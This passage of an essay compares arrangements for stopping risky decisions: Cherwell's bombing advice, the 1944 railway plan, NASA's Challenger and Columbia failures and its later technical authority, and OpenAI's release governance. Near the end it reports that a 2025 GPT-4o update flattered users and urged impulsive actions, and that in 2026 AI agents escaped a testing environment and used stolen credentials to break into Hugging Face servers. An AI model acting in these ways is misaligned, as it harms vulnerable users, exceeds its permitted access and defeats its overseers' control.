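The prediction about morale was more clearly wrong. By 1945 the main German cities were largely in ruins, but Germany fought on until Allied armies occupied it. Bombing helped the Allies by tying down guns, fighters and workers that Germany needed elsewhere, but Cherwell had promised Churchill much more.

### Snow's scientific overlord

Snow presented the quarrel as a warning about secret decisions. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture* (1960) reported his argument that in advanced industrial societies a handful of men decide in secret "whether we live or die." Cherwell's influence was his main example of "court politics", which he defined as "attempts to exert power through a man who possesses a concentration of power" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2013). In Snow's account, the critics' calculations were better, but people around the government called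 Tizard a defeatist, and Cherwell won because Churchill backed him.

Cherwell's defenders attacked Snow's historical account, and Snow answered in an appendix. He conceded some points of emphasis but, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, insisted that Cherwell's personal misjudgements were not the main issue. He argued that "we must never tolerate a scientific overlord again," even if the adviser were the wisest scientist in the world.

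Historians have replied that the policy was already settled when Cherwell wrote, and the dates support them. In September 1941 the Air Ministry calculated that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. The directive to attack civilian morale went out on 14 February 1942, and the next day Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, made sure his staff understood that crews were to aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Cherwell's paper followed six weeks later. Three days after that, J. W. Baker (1942), the Air Ministry's director of bomber operations, compared Cherwell's tonnage with an estimate by Tedder. He found only slight differences and agreed, in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, that 250,000 tons would be enough.

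The reply is right about the targets but less so about the resources. The Cabinet's Defence Committee had never pronounced on the February policy. Sir Stafford Cripps, a senior minister, had told the House of Commons on 25 February that the use of heavy bombers was under review, and the Admiralty was asking for Bomber Command's squadrons to protect shipping. Sinclair and Portal called Cherwell's calculations "simple, clear and convincing", then warned Churchill that they would hold only if the factories delivered the bombers, the bombers survived long enough, half the bombs hit the towns and nobody diverted aircraft to other work. The Air Staff most wanted Churchill to accept the last condition. Cherwell had told them little they did not already believe, but he had given Churchill the case in a page of arithmetic when their claim on the country's factories was in danger.

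Churchill circulated Cherwell's paper to the Defence Committee on 9 April. Cherwell's critics did not have the same route to the committee. Tizard sent his objections to Sinclair, whose ministry wanted the bombers, and to Cherwell himself.

In April the government asked a judge, Mr Justice Singleton, for an independent opinion on what the bombing was likely to achieve over the next six, twelve and eighteen months. He reported on 20 May that the bombing would not win the war by itself, but might prove decisive if the Russians held out. He was impartial but could not test the scientists' assumptions himself, and he did not say which of the conflicting estimates was right. Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the head of the navy, promptly quoted him in support of moving aircraft to the war at sea, and Portal answered that the report proved nothing.

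### The plan to attack the railways

Zuckerman had gone to the Mediterranean as Tedder's personal adviser and studied the results of Allied bombing in Sicily and southern Italy. He concluded that attacks on a small number of rail centres had come close to paralysing the network, because trains could not run for long without the engine sheds, repair shops and sidings concentrated there. In early 1944 he applied this conclusion to north-western Europe. He recalled in The New York Review of Books that he had wanted to make it hard for the Germans to move troops and supplies by rail, and to help bring their industry to a standstill.

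The choice of targets depended on how quickly the Germans could repair each kind of damage. Repair crews could easily replace broken track, so Zuckerman saw little point in bombing open stretches of line. Attacks on moving trains were useful but slow and dangerous, and he thought bombing bridges was a poor use of heavy bombers. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the final targets as important rail centres and heavy repair facilities across France, Belgium and western Germany. Without these, the network would recover slowly when Allied aircraft cut particular lines during the battle.

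Critics read the Italian evidence differently. The German army needed only a small part of the railways' capacity and could put its own trains first. If, for illustration, military traffic took up a fifth of the capacity, a campaign that destroyed 60 per cent would still leave the army twice what it needed, and French civilians would bear the loss. On this view, it was better to destroy bridges shortly before German reinforcements needed to cross them. The Zuckerman Archive's *Operation "Overlord". Delay and Disorganisation of enemy movement by rail* (1944) records that in March 1944 representatives of the Ministry of Economic Warfare and of the Enemy Objectives Unit, a group of analysts at the American embassy in London, examined Zuckerman's plan in detail.

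Harris rejected the railway plan at once as a diversion from the destruction of German cities, citing his own section's calculations. General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers, proposed attacking oil plants instead. Without fuel, German aircraft and tanks could not move even if the railways kept running. But General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, believed that the Germans had hidden enough fuel in depots across France to fight the first battles, so the oil attacks would take effect too late to influence them.

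### Eisenhower's decision

Eisenhower wanted the railway plan and was losing patience. On 22 March he dictated a memorandum saying he would ask to be relieved of his command if the matter was not settled at once. Two days later Tedder set out both proposals in a paper for the commanders, *Employment of Allied Air Forces in Support of "Overlord"* (Tedder, 1944). He called the attack on transport "the only plan offering a reasonable prospect" of disorganising German movement and supply in the time available.

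They met on 25 March, with Portal in the chair. The summary in the Zuckerman Archive's *Minutes of a meeting held on Saturday March 25th* (1944) lists Eisenhower, Tedder, Harris and Spaatz among those present, along with representatives of the War Office, the intelligence staff and the Ministry of Economic Warfare, but not Zuckerman. The meeting adopted the railway plan and promised to consider the oil plan seriously "after the first crisis of OVERLORD was passed", Overlord being the code name for the invasion.

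By then the commanders knew that the raids on French railway yards, which began in early March, had done better than Harris predicted. The likely harm to the French was harder to settle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War on the Rails* gives a forecast of up to 160,000 French casualties. Alarmed, Churchill appealed to President Roosevelt, who would not overrule the commanders. The bombing killed thousands of people, but far fewer than the worst forecasts implied. An expert on bomb damage could estimate the casualties, but Churchill, Roosevelt and Eisenhower had to decide whether the invasion justified them.

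### How well the railway plan worked

Tedder kept reviewing the alternatives after the decision. On 3 May he held a meeting to consider other targets. According to the Zuckerman Archive, a briefing note for the meeting asserted that none was as economical as the French transport system. Later that month fighter-bombers brought down bridges over the Seine with far fewer bombs than planners had expected, which strengthened the critics' case. In the end the Allies attacked both rail centres and bridges.

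On 25 August 1944 Zuckerman spread long charts of German railway traffic across the floor outside Tedder's office at Versailles. The charts ran from May 1940 to the end of May 1944 and covered the region administered from Brussels. Both men took them as proof that the plan had worked, but they were judging their own proposal, and the charts stopped just before the landings. The charts could show that traffic fell as the bombing went on, but not how much this delayed German divisions in June, when broken bridges, air attacks on the roads and sabotage by the French Resistance also slowed them.

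American bombers began attacking German oil plants in May 1944, and the resulting fuel shortage did great harm to the German air force and army. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, Eisenhower released the heavy bombers from the land campaign on 8 January 1945 so that they could attack oil plants that were resuming production. Walt Rostow, who had worked in the Enemy Objectives Unit, was still arguing in 1981 that Eisenhower had been wrong to choose the railway plan in March 1944. That plan almost certainly hindered the Germans in Normandy, but nobody can say with confidence that attacking oil and bridges would have hindered them less.

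### Power, criticism and error

Snow's objection to overlords applies less well to Zuckerman than it first seems. Zuckerman's backers were as determined as Cherwell's, and one of them threatened to resign. But Tedder had to put Zuckerman's plan to a meeting that included its strongest opponents, in a paper that also described the oil plan. Tedder's colleagues could not stop the plan once Eisenhower had made up his mind, but they did get a commitment to look at oil again, which mattered because the case for attacking it turned out to be strong.

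Advisers without a powerful friend made mistakes similar to Cherwell's. The Air Ministry's own staff had reached similar tonnages without his help, and the production forecast he used was the official one, rounded up. His critics had loyalties too. Blackett worked for the Admiralty, which wanted the bombers, and R. V. Jones, a physicist in wartime air intelligence, thought that Blackett had set out to prove the policy wrong for moral reasons. If Tizard had spent weekends at Chequers in Cherwell's place, Churchill would probably have heard a better forecast, but also a one-sided case for the war at sea.

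Other scientists did object. Tizard found the main errors within three weeks, and Cherwell conceded part of the point two days later, but they wrote only in private letters. A right of recorded dissent would have put Tizard's memorandum and Cherwell's reply before the Defence Committee together with the original paper. Ministers would then have known that Cherwell stood by his conclusion but no longer insisted on the numbers. Cherwell's power did harm in this case because he could take a calculation straight to Churchill, whom nobody could overrule, while the correction went to people who had reasons not to pass it on.

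Better criticism might have changed how many aircraft Bomber Command kept, though it probably would not have stopped the bombing of cities, which the Air Staff had chosen before Cherwell wrote and Tizard did not oppose in principle. In 1942 Bomber Command gave up six squadrons to Coastal Command, fewer than the navy had asked for.

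## NASA after Challenger and Columbia: engineers gain authority to stop

Cherwell gave his advice directly to Churchill, who could act on it. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets argued against launching Challenger the next morning, but the senior NASA officials in charge of the launch never heard about their objections. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. After losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, NASA began requiring managers to get the agreement of certain engineers and safety staff before accepting some risks.

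### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings to hold in the hot gas. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. In January 1985 a shuttle took off after a very cold spell in Florida, and gas blew past the first O-ring in two joints. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, found the grease behind the rings burnt black. He suspected that cold rubber was too stiff to fill the gap in time. Thiokol calculated that those rings had been at 53°F (12°C). The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

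The main call between Thiokol, Marshall and the launch site at Kennedy Space Center in Florida began at about 8.45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, which reconstructed the call from testimony, George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend launching, then asked for five minutes off the line.

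Hardy's answer had given Thiokol something close to a veto, since Marshall would not go ahead while the company said no. The five-minute break lasted thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the blackened grease. They gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

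Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That evening he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and could not. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, although Mason testified that Hardy's remark had made little difference to him. Boisjoly told the commission that management had the right to hear an engineer and then make the final decision.

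Managers whose company depended on NASA's business therefore held the power to stop the launch, and they gave it up within half an hour. The engineers could only advise, although they had less reason to please Marshall.

### The temperature data

During the call, somebody pointed out that gas had also blown past an O-ring on a flight in October 1985, when the ring was at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the damage in the cold had been much worse, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. The managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. After the accident, the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage.

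| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

Seven of the 24 flights had damage, including all four of the coldest. There are 10,626 ways to choose four flights from 24, and 35 of them include only damaged flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all have damage is therefore about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the results. The table also cannot show what would happen at 26°F, which was far colder than any earlier launch.

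The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had carried out this analysis. Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, later argued that one simple plot would have stopped the launch. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) reply that the engineers knew the O-ring temperatures for only two flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and much other data in September 1985 and received none of it. He was defending his own conduct, but if he was right about the request, the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's plot that night. Blackett had wanted his scientists in or near the operations room so that they would not lack data in this way.

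The other evidence was mixed. In a bench test, Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved them apart. At 75°F the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. But boosters fired on the ground with their rings at 47 to 50°F had not leaked, and Mulloy could cite two gas tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F. A manager could honestly have doubted that cold was the cause, but treating that doubt as a reason to launch was much harder to justify.

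### The officials who never heard

Reinartz decided not to tell Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, about the O-ring concerns. At about 11.30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, and did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-ring question was for managers at his level to decide and that the earlier teleconference with Thiokol had resolved it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept arguing for a delay after the teleconference. The managers told him that it was not his concern, and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity.

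Aldrich and Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objection, as did the launch director and the head of Kennedy. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known, which is plausible, although he said it after the accident. NASA's own safety staff could not have told them, because nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

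Dyson believed that unwelcome findings at Bomber Command got no further than Basil Dickins. At NASA, the objection got no further than two managers responsible for getting the boosters flown. NASA's rules already required them to report critical problems to Aldrich, but they had decided this one was not critical. A right of recorded dissent might have been enough to save Challenger if it had let McDonald send an objection to Moore and required Moore to answer before the launch.

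Aldrich did hear a different objection that morning. Ice covered the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, could not predict where the ice would go when the engines lit. A Rockwell vice president told Aldrich at a meeting that the company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this to mean a small extra risk that nobody could quantify, and went ahead. The commission found that Rockwell's position had been ambiguous and that the ice did not cause the accident. If the rules had required Rockwell's sign-off, its representative would have had to say yes or no.

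### Columbia, January 2003

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at headquarters whose head reported to the agency's Administrator. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that this official had never received direct authority over safety work across the agency. The safety offices at NASA's centres still relied on funding from the programmes they checked, an arrangement government auditors had criticised in 1990. NASA officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice.

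Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank hit the left wing. Launch film did not show how badly the wing was damaged. Bob Page, who chaired the group studying the film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, to obtain military images of the wing in orbit, the first of three such requests. According to the accident investigation board's account, as reproduced by Spaceflight Now, NASA also missed at least eight opportunities to discover the damage.

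The engineers studying the strike formed a Debris Assessment Team. According to a NASA training case study (2013), it had more than thirty members, including safety staff and Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer who pressed for images. Another NASA case study (2013) explains that standing procedures should have made the group a "Tiger Team", with defined duties inside the mission's organisation. Nobody gave it that status, so it had little direct connection to the managers running the flight.

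Rocha sent the team's request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, heard that somebody wanted images but could not find anyone with an official requirement for them. She later said she never learned of the engineers' requests. The New York Times (2003) reported that NASA withdrew one informal request, and that a senior official at headquarters turned down an offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency. The engineers were in much the same position as Lund in 1986. They had to show that the damage was serious before managers would approve the images, but they needed the images to find out how serious it was.

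Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. An engineering study done for the investigation concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but might have been possible if NASA had recognised the damage early. The team needed the authority to order a photograph of the shuttle. A veto over launches could not have helped, because Columbia was already in orbit.

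### An authority outside the programme

The board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body to grant waivers (exemptions from a standard). Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

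These duties addressed particular failures before Challenger. In 1985, after serious damage to an O-ring, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row without Aldrich or Moore knowing. Marshall also stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich received no anomaly reports on it. Under the board's scheme, a manager who wanted to fly could not have waived the constraint or changed the classification alone. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

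In 2002 an outside task force had gone further, proposing that a safety office hold one of three "keys" to each launch, with NASA and the operating contractor holding the others, so that the office could stop any launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this solution was imperfect, but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt preparations for a flight or intervene after launch.

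### The submarine safety programme

The board compared NASA with three organisations that it thought managed high risks well. One was SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme that the US Navy created in 1963 after the Thresher sank on a test dive with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room and that the crew could not then empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface.

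SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep the sea out of a submarine and those that bring the submarine back up if it floods. For each part, the shipyard must hold recorded evidence that it meets the requirements, such as a material certificate, a weld inspection or a test result. An engineer's assurance is not enough. Without this evidence, the Navy does not certify the submarine for unrestricted diving.

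The Navy divides control of the work among three parties. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow any departure from them, and a safety office audits compliance. The programme manager can choose the cheapest or quickest option, but only from those the technical authority accepts. Under such a system, Thiokol would have had to produce evidence that the O-rings worked at 26°F, and it had no such evidence from a full booster.

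Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, with 99 men. The Navy had postponed part of Scorpion's safety work and had not certified the submarine under SUBSAFE. At the old rate, about twenty more submarines would have sunk by now, so luck cannot explain the difference.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE. Many of the submarines lost earlier were primitive, and some were lost to collisions and fires, which the programme does not cover. The cause of Scorpion's loss is still disputed, so her loss is not good evidence of what happens to an uncertified submarine. SUBSAFE also had an easier task than NASA's engineers, because the Navy could specify in advance most of what a sound hull and piping system required. Nobody had written a requirement for how much foam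 could safely hit a shuttle's wing, since the design did not allow for any.

### Who can refuse, and who accepts the risk

NASA now has two lines of authority, both starting from the Administrator. One runs through the mission directorates to programme and project managers, who control budgets and schedules. The other runs through the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer to named people at the centres and in the programmes, who hold what NASA calls technical authority. Under the rules of NASA's Ames Research Center, engineers have a reporting chain independent of project management for waivers, anomalies, reviews and dissents.

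Holders of technical authority can reject a request for relief from a requirement in their field. For mission assurance requirements, NASA gives this power to its safety chief, who delegates most of it to the safety authority in each programme but keeps some subjects, such as orbital debris. Holders of technical authority can also refuse to agree that a remaining risk to the crew or the mission is acceptable. The programme manager formally accepts such a risk, but needs their agreement and the consent of those who will bear it, normally the astronauts or their representatives.

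If the holder of technical authority refuses to sign off, the manager can take the matter to the next level, and the Administrator can overrule everyone, so the holder does not have a final veto. Technical authority is also less separate from the programmes than the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted, because much of it runs through the directors of NASA's centres, who have an interest in keeping the projects that employ their staff.

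Other employees can file a formal dissent, a name NASA adopted when it revised its governance handbook in August 2020 (NASA, 2023). The two sides present their views together to the next level of management. According to NASA training slides, managers at least two levels above the original decision must also learn of the dispute, and a dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal as far as the Administrator. In 1986, Aldrich was two levels above Mulloy, so the rule would have required that he be told. The Thiokol engineers worked for a contractor, but some Marshall engineers shared their doubts and could have used such a rule.

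The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and safety chief both voted against launching Discovery on the second shuttle flight after Columbia because they were worried about foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, then Administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the orbiter. Discovery returned safely in July. This does not prove Griffin right, since most shuttle flights with a known defect ended safely. But the objection had reached the Administrator, who had to accept the risk openly and give his reasons.

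### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time on 5 June 2024, taking Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station for a planned stay of eight to fourteen days. On the way it leaked helium and five of its small steering thrusters failed. Ground tests suggested that overheated Teflon seals had blocked the flow of propellant. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring the crew home safely, but NASA's engineers could not predict with enough confidence how the thrusters would behave on the return.

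On 24 August Bill Nelson, then Administrator, announced that Starliner would return without its crew. He referred to the lost shuttles when explaining why NASA needed to hear bad news. Starliner landed safely in September. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after about nine months in space.

The Starliner decision was nearly the reverse of the Challenger decision. The contractor wanted to bring the crew home on Starliner, NASA's engineers were uncertain, and NASA treated the uncertainty as a reason to stop. By NASA's account, all its organisations polled at the final review favoured an empty return, so nobody had to override a refusal. Engineers' doubts therefore reached the top of the agency, but the case does not show whether the formal power to refuse affected the outcome. NASA also had another spacecraft available, and refusing would have been much harder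 if Starliner had been the only way home.

Officials working under the same rules had approved the launch in June, knowing of one helium leak. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation report of about 300 pages and classified the flight as a "Type A" mishap, the same category as the Challenger and Columbia disasters (Bloomberg, *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters*, 2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists hardware failures and gaps in testing among the causes. The investigators also blamed NASA's leadership and culture (Astronomy, *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, 2026) and described communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct (Republic World, *Technical Difficulties Apparent*, 2026).

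Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator in 2026, said that the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry its crews had influenced engineering and operational decisions, according to the news aggregator Particle's *NASA Releases Starliner Test Findings, Declares Type A Mishap*. This was the most damaging finding for technical authority, because separating engineers from a programme's budget and schedule does not protect them from a goal that the whole agency shares, including the Administrator to whom they would appeal. Only people outside NASA can check a decision at that level. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after the Apollo fire of 1967, would brief Congress on the matter, but the panel can only advise.

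### Too few accidents to measure

NASA's history shows that engineers with a separate line of authority can force a decision to a higher level, as they did in 2006, but we cannot tell from it how many accidents this has prevented. The shuttle had flown 113 times by the end of Columbia's last mission, with two losses, and flew 22 more times without a loss before NASA retired it in 2011. If the risk had stayed at 2 in 113 per flight, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been (111/113)²², or about 68 per cent, so a clean record was likely even if the reforms had achieved nothing.

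NASA would have needed 168 consecutive safe flights to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and the shuttle flew only 135 times in all. Researchers can compare banks that have strong risk officers with banks that have weak ones, but NASA is a single case. After Columbia, NASA also changed the foam on the fuel tank, inspected each orbiter in space and prepared rescue flights. Any of these measures could have saved a crew even if no engineer had refused to sign.

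## OpenAI: who decides on a release

OpenAI has followed the wartime rule more closely than NASA has. Its safety staff study a model and make recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release it. A committee of the board of directors has the strongest power to stop a release, but it depends on management for much of its information.

### The safety board shared with Microsoft

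OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board while Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine. The board was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that year, told The New York Times that, as he understood it, Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after finding out.

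Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, then corrected itself and said that Bing had run a small test with an early version of GPT-4, which the board had not reviewed beforehand but had approved later. The board could review only what one of the companies brought to it. There was still disagreement about how much the lapse mattered. A small test is less serious than a full launch, but members of the public were already using the model, and a later approval could not protect them.

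### The Safety Advisory Group

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the procedure it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. A month earlier its directors had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the hierarchy in that version. A Preparedness Team tested the models, and a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the team's work and recommended what to do. The chief executive appointed the group's members to one-year terms and could overrule the group.

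OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and was still using the new version to rate its models in November 2026. The ratings cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI systems to improve AI. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

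Suppose tests put a new model at High for biological weapons. Staff report on the model's capabilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company, then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. In a paper for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the group as evaluating risk levels, thresholds and ways to reduce risk. The group can recommend release, further testing or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, who can approve or reject it.

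The group's role is therefore advisory, because leadership can release a model against its recommendation without going to anyone higher. At Anthropic, a named officer has a formal part in the decision. OpenAI's group is still in a stronger position than most wartime scientists were. The framework requires it to review the safeguards on a High or Critical model, so managers who follow the framework cannot forget to consult the group, as Coastal Command apparently forgot to consult its scientists when it chose the 600-pound bomb.

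Leadership is also bound by the rule about safeguards, but OpenAI has set no figure for how much risk may remain, so leadership judges its own compliance. SUBSAFE, the submarine programme, leaves much less room for such judgment, but OpenAI could not easily copy it because nobody knows how to list every way a new model might cause harm. A vague standard is probably unavoidable for now, which makes it more important who applies it.

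OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It has promised first to confirm that the risks have changed, to say publicly what it is doing, and to check that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise meaningfully. A reasonable argument for this is that keeping one model back does little good if the public can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But OpenAI's leadership would be judging whether the conditions applied while a competitor was taking the company's customers. Shared rules would reduce that pressure, and in September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

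### What the board can reverse

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman, in May 2024. That September the committee became independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. Its other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. OpenAI said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board would oversee launches. Peters, a reporter at The Verge, noted that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns.

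Under the Preparedness Framework, the board can also reverse leadership's decision or order a different course. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, the attorney general of Delaware described the committee's power in stronger terms, saying it could require the company to halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

It is unclear whether the committee has ever used this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a delay until the company had met certain conditions, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. If it never has, leadership may bring it only well-prepared releases, its members may rarely object, or they may not hear about the difficult cases.

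The committee can stop a release, but it may not hear of a safety objection, because its briefings come from the managers whose decisions it reviews. NASA's launch director had the power to stop the Challenger launch but never heard of the engineers' objection. If two members of the Safety Advisory Group thought a model's safeguards were too weak and the rest did not, a briefing might give only the group's recommendation. A right to record dissent and have it copied to the committee would then help more than a second veto.

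In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in the European Union and in California, where the Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish such a framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Act obliges a developer to follow what it has published and protects employees who report serious dangers. It therefore gives OpenAI's managers a legal reason to follow their own procedure, but it gives the safety staff no power to delay a release.

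### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that posed a danger the company's Preparedness Framework did not cover. The new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for people in poor mental health. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

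Before the launch, the company's automated tests and an A/B test both looked good. In an A/B test, a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of everyone else. But some of the expert testers who had tried the model by hand said that it "felt slightly off", according to OpenAI's post-mortem, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, adds that the company had asked the testers to concentrate on tone and style but had not told them to look for flattery. The automated tests didn't measure flattery either.

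OpenAI decided to launch because of the "positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. It did not say who made the decision. The testers could only advise, and the Safety Advisory Group did not provide a second check because flattery was not one of the dangers in the framework.

The A/B test was a poor way to detect this fault, because people often like flattery, at least for a few days. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had started out thinking there was a 10 per cent chance that the update had a serious fault of this kind. Suppose too that a sound update had a 90 per cent chance of pleasing users and a flattering one an 80 per cent chance, while the testers would feel uneasy about 10 per cent of sound updates and half of the faulty ones. The calculation starts from odds of 1 to 9 that the update is faulty:

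- after the A/B test: (1 × 0.8) to (9 × 0.9), or 0.8 to 8.1, which is a 9 per cent chance of a fault
- after the testers' comments as well: (0.8 × 0.5) to (8.1 × 0.1), or 0.40 to 0.81, which is a 33 per cent chance

The figures are invented, and the second step assumes that the testers' reactions were independent of the users'. But with any similar figures, the users' approval hardly changes the odds, because OpenAI would probably have seen it either way. The testers' unease changes the odds a good deal, although nobody could quantify it, just as Boisjoly could not quantify his concern about the cold O-rings in 1986.

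OpenAI had a case for launching anyway, because it could withdraw the update within days, as it did, whereas nobody can recall a shuttle after the boosters light. A company that held back every update that made some tester uneasy would release very little, and it would delay some fixes to the current version. However, a short delay would have given someone time to ask the testers what they meant and write a test for it, and the new version was apparently not urgent.

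Blackett's rule that analysts should keep silent unless convinced would not have helped, because OpenAI's testers had only an impression. Whoever decided on the release needed to hear a weak doubt early and judge how seriously to take it. The testers did speak, but whoever decided gave their doubt too little weight.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reported that OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a launch, as it does other safety risks. OpenAI's post-mortem listed deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality among these problems. OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even if the A/B tests looked good.

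After this change, a manager could no longer answer a tester's objection by pointing to good numbers. But OpenAI did not say who would give the new approval, or whether a tester who still objected could appeal to anyone else. Its promise that "we" will block a launch left the power with whoever had approved the GPT-4o update. If OpenAI had required a named head of testing to sign off, a manager in a hurry would have had to persuade that person or ask a superior to overrule them.

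### Astra and the August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, a report for Time, Heath (2026) describes the escaped model as unreleased. A veto over releases would therefore have come too late, and OpenAI needed someone with the power to stop work inside its research department.

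Immediately after the incident, management used that power to stop running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job which could restart.

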